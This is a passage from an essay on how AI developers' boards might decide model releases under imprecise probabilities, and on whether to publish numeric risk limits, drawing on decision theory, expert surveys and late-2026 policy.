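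*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) rejects this view but gives an example in its favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A 54% probability that the next object will be toothpaste is hard to defend over 18% or 91%, and more computing power wouldn't help.

People who favour precise credences can reply that the coins differ in how new evidence affects us. One more head would barely change your credence about the familiar coin but could change it a lot for the unfamiliar one. This is a good reply but an incomplete one, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't explain why someone with the same credence about both coins would rather bet on the familiar one.

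An imprecise credence can also be too wide to be useful. Somebody who starts with a range from 0 to 100% will still have that range after any ordinary evidence, because such evidence can't change a credence of exactly 0 or 100%. A developer who literally meant that the chance of catastrophe "could be anything" could learn nothing from testing. A range from 0.1% to 5% doesn't have this problem. If a test result is ten times likelier when a model is safe than when it is dangerous, Bayes' theorem lowers the range to about 0.01% to 0.5%.

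### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that nobody has explained how a perfectly rational person with an imprecise credence should act. Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, on any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | Rain | No rain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, you care only about money, and your opinion about rain won't change between the offers. You might reasonably take only one of the bets, but refusing both means giving up a guaranteed $5.

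With a precise credence, you would never refuse both bets. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one is always attractive. If your credence instead runs from 10% to 80%, Bet A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. Many rules for imprecise credences then make each bet optional, and so allow you to refuse both.

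Elga considers several repairs. One is to evaluate bets at the midpoint of your range, 45%, so that a ticket paying $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to you. But if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is presumably too thin to support a price of exactly $45. Another is to plan to take Bet B whenever you refuse Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered you Bet A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently in the two cases.

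Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that one rule escapes the argument, which is to choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. If you follow this rule and think ahead, you will take Bet A, because you foresee that you would then take Bet B too and gain $5 for certain, whereas if you refused Bet A you would also refuse Bet B.

This rule can require you to pay to avoid information, as the philosopher Roger White's coin puzzle helps to show. Someone takes a sentence you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, making sure that the true one is on the heads side. They paint over the heads and tails markings and toss the coin. Before you look, your credence in heads is 50%. If you see the sentence facing up, the coin landed heads if and only if the sentence is true, and you have no idea whether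 it is. Your credence in heads therefore widens to the whole range from 0 to 100%, and the same happens if you see the denial.

Suppose you can win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails. Before you look, the bet is worth $2.50. After you look, its worst expected value is −$10, so you would refuse it whatever you saw. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look. For similar reasons, a board that judged releases by their worst case might turn down a free audit.

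Other philosophers defend the permissive rules. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that letting someone refuse both bets can be legitimate. Moss (2014), in *Credal Dilemmas*, goes further and treats choices made over time as evidence *for* imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if no decision rule worked, people could still have good reason to suspend judgment.

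The implicit risk tolerance argument doesn't require settling this dispute. Elga's argument, like the coherence arguments, is about how people ought to be, and a real board may have an imprecise credence even if it shouldn't.

### One release under every rule

Suppose a board agrees on its values but has an imprecise credence. It counts a successful release as 1, holding back as 0 and mass death as −99. L is therefore 99 times B, and the break-even probability is 1%. If the probability of mass death is p, going ahead has an expected value of

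(1 − p) × 1 − 99p = 1 − 100p.

The board's credence ranges from 0.1% to 5%, so this expected value ranges from 0.9 down to −4. Holding back is worth 0 whatever p is.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin expected utility | Pick the option with the best worst case | Hold back |
| Maximax | Pick the option with the best best case | Go ahead |
| Hurwicz | Pick the option with the best weighted average of worst and best cases | Depends on the weight |
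| E-admissibility | Pick any option that is best under at least one probability in the set | Either |
| Maximality | Pick any option that no single alternative beats under every probability in the set | Either |
| Bewley | Keep the status quo unless an alternative beats it under every probability in the set | Whichever is the status quo |

**Maximin.** The worst case for going ahead is −4, which is less than 0, so the board holds back. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule an axiomatic foundation in 1989, with a theorem much like Savage's. They weakened one of the usual axioms and added another, that someone who likes two gambles equally likes a mixture of them at least as much. Anyone whose preferences obey the new axioms acts as if they maximised the worst expected value over a set of probabilities, and there is only one such set. A complete record of that person's choices would therefore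 identify a range of probabilities, rather than the single number it would identify under Savage's axioms.

**Hurwicz.** This rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is a compromise between pessimism and optimism. If the worst case gets a weight of w, going ahead is better when

−4w + 0.9(1 − w) > 0,

which means that w must be below 0.9/4.9, or about 18%. A board that gave equal weight to both cases would value going ahead at −1.55 and hold back. To approve the release, it would have to be quite an optimistic board.

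**E-admissibility and maximality.** Going ahead is best if p is 0.5%, and holding back is best if p is 3%. Both values are in the set, so Levi's E-admissibility permits either choice. The statistician Peter Walley's maximality also permits either, because neither option is better than the other at every value in the range.

These rules always agree when there are only two options, but can disagree when there are three. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) shows this with a set of bets on a coin. Suppose the board could also release the model to a few partners, for 40% of the benefit and half the risk. This beats holding back if p is below about 0.8%, and beats a full release if p is above about 1.2%. It is never the best of the three, so E-admissibility rules it out. But neither alternative beats it at every value of p, so maximality permits it.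 Someone who sees a limited release as the obvious compromise might take this as a reason to favour maximality, or might decide that this particular compromise is a poor one.

In Levi's full theory, the person's values can then narrow the choice among the E-admissible options. If the board's next concern is to avoid the worst outcome, it will hold back after all.

Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* also drops the requirement that people be able to rank every pair of options. In his theory, a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. If the model is unreleased and nobody has been promised it, the status quo is to hold back, so the board does. With the same credence and values, the board would go ahead if the release were already scheduled and customers were waiting, because the status quo would then arguably be to release.

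Whoever decides what counts as the status quo may therefore decide the outcome. Williams and Freund had a similar worry about the new starting point in Anthropic's policy. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, points out that deferring to the status quo can also stop a society from learning whether an innovation is any good.

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, connect Bewley's rule with maximin. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. In their model, the board could convince others to accept the release only if releasing were better than holding back under every probability in the set. Here, neither option is better under every probability.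 If the board then defaults to the option whose value is certain, it will choose as maximin requires.

A company that exposes other people to a risk should arguably be able to convince them, not just withstand their objections. But this is a moral claim that doesn't follow from any of the theorems.

### What going ahead would reveal

Suppose the board releases the model, and an observer knows that its break-even probability is 1%. If the board follows maximin, its upper probability must be below 1%, whereas if it follows maximax, only its lower probability must be below 1%. Under either permissive rule, the lower probability must be no higher than 1% and the upper probability could be anything, so a board whose credence ran from 0.5% to 90% would be allowed to release the model.

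An observer who doesn't know the rule can conclude only that the board's lower probability is no higher than 1%. For most developers, the observer learns little new from this.

A series of decisions may not reveal the board's credence either. Suppose that after the release, the board can pay 2 units for a patch that removes all the remaining risk. E-admissibility permits the board to release the model, which makes sense only if p is below 1%, and then to buy the patch, which makes sense only if p is above 2%. An observer who calculated the board's credence from both decisions would get a contradiction. The board would also end up with 1 − 2 = −1 for certain, when it could have had 0 by holding back, which is a version of Elga's problem that a company might encounter.

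Levi accepted this sort of consequence. In a similar case that Elga quotes, he denied that a rational agent must use the same probability in both decisions. A maximin board that thought ahead would avoid the loss, because it would foresee buying the patch and so decide not to release the model.

When a permissive rule allows both options, the choice must depend on something else, such as revenue, a rival's launch date or the chief executive's mood. So a company with an imprecise credence may have no implicit numeric limit, but it does have a way of choosing when its credence doesn't settle the question, and it probably hasn't told anyone what that is. The implicit risk tolerance argument therefore still works as a complaint about an unstated rule rather than an unstated number.

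### A limit on the upper probability

The board can set a precise limit even if its estimate is imprecise. For example, it can set a limit of exactly 1% and apply it to its upper probability. A release with an upper probability of 5% then fails. The board doesn't need to know where in the range the true probability lies, just as an engineer doesn't need to know the exact strength of a beam to reject one that might be too weak.

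However, a limit stated only as "1%" would be ambiguous. If a board's credence runs from 0.1% to 5%, the release passes if the limit applies to the lower probability and fails if it applies to the upper. It also fails at the arithmetic midpoint of 2.55% but passes at the geometric midpoint of about 0.7%. A company could state its limit truthfully and still leave the public with the wrong idea of what it would release.

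To bring the upper probability from 5% to 1%, the board would need evidence at least 5.2 times more likely if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. A good set of tests might provide that. Relying on a record of safe releases would take much longer. If each release carried the same independent risk, the company would need 299 releases in a row without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* treats some standard uses of statistical confidence as similar to reasoning with sets of probabilities.

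The weak point of such a limit is the choice of what goes into the set. Adding one adviser who says 10% would double the board's upper probability, and removing Director B would cut it to 0.1%. Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective. A company also benefits under the limit from sounding more certain than it is, and a scheme that reliably rewarded honesty instead would be hard to design. With precise forecasts, some scoring methods give forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a proof that no such method exists for imprecise forecasts. Someone other than the company's management should probably have a say in whose estimates count.

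Judging everything by the upper probability may also be too cautious, because one person with an unreasonably high estimate could block every release. The board could exclude opinions it can show are badly reasoned, or put a Hurwicz weight somewhat below 100% on the upper probability. Either would be a choice about risk that the board could state in a sentence.

Even great uncertainty about the absolute risk makes no difference to the choice if the marginal risk is clear. Suppose the chance of catastrophe if the company holds back is somewhere between 1% and 20%, and the company is confident that going ahead would add exactly half a percentage point. With the values in the worked case, going ahead is then better by between 0.30 and 0.49 units throughout the range, so every rule in the table permits it. But developers are rarely so sure of their marginal risk. If the company thought going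 ahead might cut the risk by one point or add five, the rules would again give different answers.

### Vague limits

The limit can also be imprecise. A board might have a good estimate of the risk but be unsure how bad mass death would be relative to how good success would be. If it can only narrow the ratio to between 49 and 199, its break-even probability lies between 0.5% and 2%. It should then go ahead if the risk is 0.3% and hold back if it is 3%, but it has no settled answer at 1%.

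The board has to decide what it values, or at least where to draw a line. More testing won't help with this, because the board isn't missing any facts about the model.

A limit of "about 1%" is vague in the stricter sense because it has no definite ends, unlike "somewhere between 0.5% and 2%". In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) argues that credences are usually vague to some degree and that precise and imprecise probabilities describe different aspects of them. He combines the two in one model. A board could similarly state its limit as a central figure with a range around it.

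Vague limits are common and can work well. The FAA's "on the order of one in a billion" still rules out an airplane with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The danger is that a company can justify small increases near the limit. If it accepts a 1% risk, it can argue that 1.1% is hardly worse, and later that 1.2% is hardly worse than 1.1%. If it reasons this way at each release, it could drift to 5%.

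The board can prevent this by choosing an exact figure inside the vague zone. Legislators do the same when they set a voting age, because people mature gradually but election officials need an exact rule. Any figure from 0.5% to 2% would be somewhat arbitrary, and a cautious board would choose 0.5%.

When both the estimate and the limit are ranges, some verdicts are still clear. The board should go ahead if its upper probability is below 0.5%, and hold back if its lower probability is above 2%. If its credence ranges from 0.1% to 5%, neither condition holds, and the board must choose both a figure and a rule before it can say whether the release is within its limit.

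## Whether an implied limit should be published as a number

A board can choose a numeric limit and a rule for applying it without publishing either, so the case for publishing depends on what anyone gains from seeing the number.

### What outsiders could do with the number

Publishing an implied limit as a number would let critics compare it with limits in other industries. Suppose a company publishes a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that a model helps somebody kill more than 100,000 people in the year after its release. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations treat even 1 in a billion as unacceptable. The company would be allowing itself the British figure for an event 100 times as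 deadly. It might have a good reason, perhaps that its models bring much larger benefits, but it would have to give one. Critics couldn't make this comparison if the company had promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

Outsiders could also spot inconsistencies between limits. If the same company accepted a 1 in 500 chance of a cyberattack that kills 100,000 people, its two limits would allow 200 expected deaths from hacking and 10 from biology. Nobody could see this difference by comparing capability thresholds for hacking and biology. Koessler and colleagues note that a company could find such mismatches without setting limits, just by estimating its risks, so this is partly an argument for making estimates.

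Finally, if a limit is published as a number, outsiders can measure any later loosening. US regulators once had separate limits for the three main hazards of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast), each set at 30 in a million. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which was about 11% looser than the combined 90 in a million. The change was small, but outsiders could calculate it, which they couldn't do if a company changed "acceptable" to "appropriate". A company can also loosen a limit without changing the number, by narrowing the definition of the harm or by counting risk per model instead of per year, so it has to publish its definitions too.

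### Setting the limit before the results

A company that has just spent heavily on training a model has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable, however large it is. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the company to set its limit before it estimates the risk. Campos and colleagues would have it set the limit before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. The physicists who called a 1 in 10,000 bound on the probability of destroying the Earth "comfortable" had no earlier limit to check it against.

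Once a limit is published as a number, the temptation is to adjust the risk estimate instead, as Koessler and colleagues concede. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, an analyst whose draft estimate is 1 in 8,000 will probably feel some pressure to reconsider it. One of their remedies is to ask separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that none of them controls the total. But this doesn't help if they all err in the same direction. If five assessors each lower their probability by a fifth, the product falls by about two-thirds, and 1 in 8,000 becomes about 1 in 24,000. Regulators may need to make their own estimates as a check.

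A company could get much of the benefit of setting a limit early by giving it to an auditor in confidence, but publishing the limit lets everyone else check that it was set early.

### A number made up on demand

A board that has never had a limit may invent one when asked. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have found that people often construct their preferences when questioned, and that the form of the question affects the answer. A discussion that starts from 1 in 1,000 will probably end at a different figure from one that starts from 1 in a million. If the board then published the result as the limit it had always applied, it would mislead the public.

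The company can avoid this by saying that the limit is new, and a new limit can still guide its future decisions. The board can also test the figure against past decisions. If it adopts 1 in 10,000 and then finds that its analysts put last spring's release at 1 in 2,000, either the limit is too strict or the company should restrict that model.

Numbers can also look more scientific than they are. "1 in 10,000", for example, looks like an engineer's measurement. Participants in the workshop at the French summit warned that a bias towards quantification can conceal how much a probabilistic threshold depends on value judgments. The company can reduce this problem by publishing its reasons with the figure and using no more digits than those reasons support.

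### Agreeing without a figure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, that people who disagree about fundamental values can often still agree on what to do. For example, everyone on a committee may want to protect an endangered species, one member for nature's sake and another because the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought judges are often wise to leave the deeper reasons unsettled.

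The two directors who voted for the same release had an agreement of this kind. Director A's break-even probability was 0.2% and Director B's was 9.1%. If they had been required to agree on a single limit, they might have argued for a month and released nothing.

But people can also agree on a number without agreeing on the reasons for it. Drivers accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour to improve safety, save fuel or reduce noise, and few could work out why it should be 60. The two directors could similarly settle on 0.2% as a compromise.

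That wouldn't settle whether to release the model, because director A puts the risk at 0.1% and director B puts it at 5%. They would still have to decide whose estimate to use. The objection is a serious one here, since asking for numbers could break up a working agreement. But the people exposed to the risk would presumably like to know that one of the directors sees a 1 in 20 chance of mass death. A judge who leaves the theory unsettled still has to publish the ruling, and the losing side can often appeal. If the directors can't agree on a limit, they can publish both figures.

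### Who may set a limit for everyone?

A company has no obvious right to decide how much risk eight billion people should bear. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and conclude that "ideally regulators, but at least companies" should define the limits. Campos and colleagues also prefer that regulators set them. Until regulators do, they think developers should consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

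The objection is right that a company shouldn't set a limit for everybody, but this doesn't support keeping the limit secret, since the company has no more right to apply an unpublished one. Koessler and colleagues add that people should start discussing the value judgments behind a limit sooner because they are so hard.

Publishing could still do some harm if regulators copied the company's figure. In October 2026 Anthropic faced similar criticism over a draft bill that put figures on how much harm would justify government action. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. A company can lower this risk by calling its limit provisional and explaining how it chose the figure, so that regulators can challenge its reasoning.

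### How much weight should the number carry?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. Companies may also compare a risk estimate directly with the limit, as one consideration among several. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto, or run more tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

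The limit should inform the capability thresholds and the final decision without determining either. A company could keep a capability threshold that looked too lax according to its risk estimates if the capability had substantial benefits, or if the company had good reason to distrust the estimates. Koessler and colleagues give the limit this role mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, a problem that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also describes. If the estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would give the limits more weight, and they would eventually like regulators to set the limits.

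If the board can override a figure, the highest risk it will accept is above that figure, and outsiders don't know by how much. The FAA and ONR also treat their figures as guidelines, but they are regulators judging somebody else's plant or airplane, whereas an AI company would be making exceptions for itself. So a company that adopts this approach should publish every override, with the estimate and the reasons. Koessler and colleagues' three steps concern how to set and use limits, and a company could follow all of them without publishing anything.

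Better estimates may take a while. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and compares two methods. In one, experts estimate how much AI changes the probability of each step in an attack. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain events depend on one another, to estimate whether a risk has crossed a set threshold. Both depend on experts giving good probabilities where there is little historical data. The paper lists open questions without trying to resolve them.

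### What the experts said

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much they agreed with 98 statements. The authors came from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, and ran the survey in September and October 2024. They invited 268 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, though not all answered every question. Scores run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

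| Statement | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk limits | 1.44 |
| Risk limits should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numeric ranges | 0.62 |
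| Risk limits should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk limit should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| Risk limits should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

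The experts broadly supported letting risk limits inform decisions, but were lukewarm about making those limits numeric. Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numeric, the highest share for any statement. Far fewer were neutral about a strict rule, so its average score of zero must mostly reflect agreement and disagreement cancelling out. The experts also showed no enthusiasm for Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour.

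The two statements that left companies in sole charge, even temporarily, were the least popular. That is awkward for anyone who wants companies to publish their own limits until regulators act, although Campos and colleagues' public consultations would presumably make the idea more acceptable.

Basing capability thresholds on risk limits is the central step in Koessler and colleagues' recommendation, and companies would have to carry it out. Private-sector respondents were neutral on this step (−0.08), while other respondents were mildly in favour (0.70).

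The survey is weak evidence at best. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. The table also has no statement about whether a company should publish its limit. Respondents answered before most companies had published a safety framework.

### What to publish

A company could disclose its limit in several forms. All the figures below are invented except the 10%, which is an illustration from Campos and colleagues.

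| Form | Example | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single number | "1 in 20,000" | The rough size of the accepted risk | The harm, the period and whose estimate counts |
| Range | "Between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 10,000" | How unsettled the board is | What the board does inside the range |
| Cap on the upper probability | "No release if our highest estimate is above 1 in 20,000" | What happens when estimates disagree | Who makes the estimates |
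| Limit on a described scenario | At most a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | The harm and the period | How severe the damage is, and all other scenarios |
| Decision rule with assumed benefits | "Benefits, valued at 5,000 lives, must be ten times the expected deaths" | Why the limit is where it is | Whether the estimates are any good |

Even the scenario limit needs careful reading, because it allows a 65% chance over ten years. If five companies each applied it to their own models and the risks were independent, the combined chance in a single year would be 41%.

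The decision rule is the most informative, because readers can recalculate the limit with their own values. If the worst attack considered would kill 10 million people, the rule in the table allows 500 expected deaths, or a chance of 1 in 20,000. Someone who values the benefits at only 500 lives would want a limit of 1 in 200,000.

The hard part is valuing the benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should outweigh one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics, and used airlines' revenue to measure the benefits. An AI company's revenue would be a poor measure because it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances.

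A company can combine several of these forms in one short statement. An invented company might publish the following.

> We adopted this limit on 11 January 2027. We will not release a model if anyone on our panel thinks there is more than a 1 in 20,000 chance that it will cause, within three years, a biological attack that kills between 1 million and 10 million people. We count only attacks that would not have happened without the release. The limit for all the models we release in a year, taken together, is 1 in 5,000. The panel has seven members, three of whom work for us, and we publish all seven estimates. We value the benefits of a typical release at 5,000 lives saved, and require them to be at least ten times the expected deaths. Two of our last three releases would have met this limit. The highest estimate for the other was 1 in 8,000, and we have now restricted it. Our board can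 override the limit by a unanimous vote, and must publish its reasons within a week. We have no agreed limit for anything worse, including human extinction and a lasting loss of human control. Our directors' own figures for extinction range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 2,000. We will replace this limit when a regulator sets one.

The limit covers three years because, as Koessler and colleagues note, developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a 12-month limit would miss some attacks.

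Critics could dispute the figure of 5,000 lives, the choice of panel members, or the company's ability to know which attacks would have happened anyway. The admission about extinction would probably attract the most attention. If the company applied its ten-to-one rule to the deaths of eight billion people, the limit would be 1 in 16 million, and current methods probably could not show that a frontier model's risk is that low. The company would then have to stop releasing models, claim far larger benefits, or explain why the rule doesn't apply to extinction.

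### Numeric limits by late 2026

No frontier developer, regulator or bill appears to have set a limit on the probability of a specified catastrophe. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Stelling and colleagues likewise found vague wording in company frameworks.

xAI has come closest. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) scored five companies on whether they attached probabilities to most of their risks. xAI got 75%, OpenAI 10%, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta nothing. The score for xAI looks generous, given that Stelling and colleagues later gave no company as much as 25% for defining a risk tolerance. The November edition from the Future of Life Institute lists xAI's actual figures. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted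 questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are test scores, not probabilities of harm. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions might be harmless, or it might have answered the one that mattered. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), xAI also defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic damage, which puts numbers on the severity of the harm.

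Governments have mostly asked for disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Jackson and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice lets companies express a risk estimate either as a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros or in words such as "moderate". The Code also requires a safety margin when companies apply their criteria for accepting risk, which would fit well with a cap on the upper probability.

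Anthropic's draft federal bill has similar figures to California's law. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These figures set how severe the harm must be, but not how probable. Nobody can show that a frontier model has zero chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so the bill's effect depends almost entirely on what "threatened" means. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical limit that includes both severity and probability, pairing $500 million of economic damage with a probability of 1% a year.
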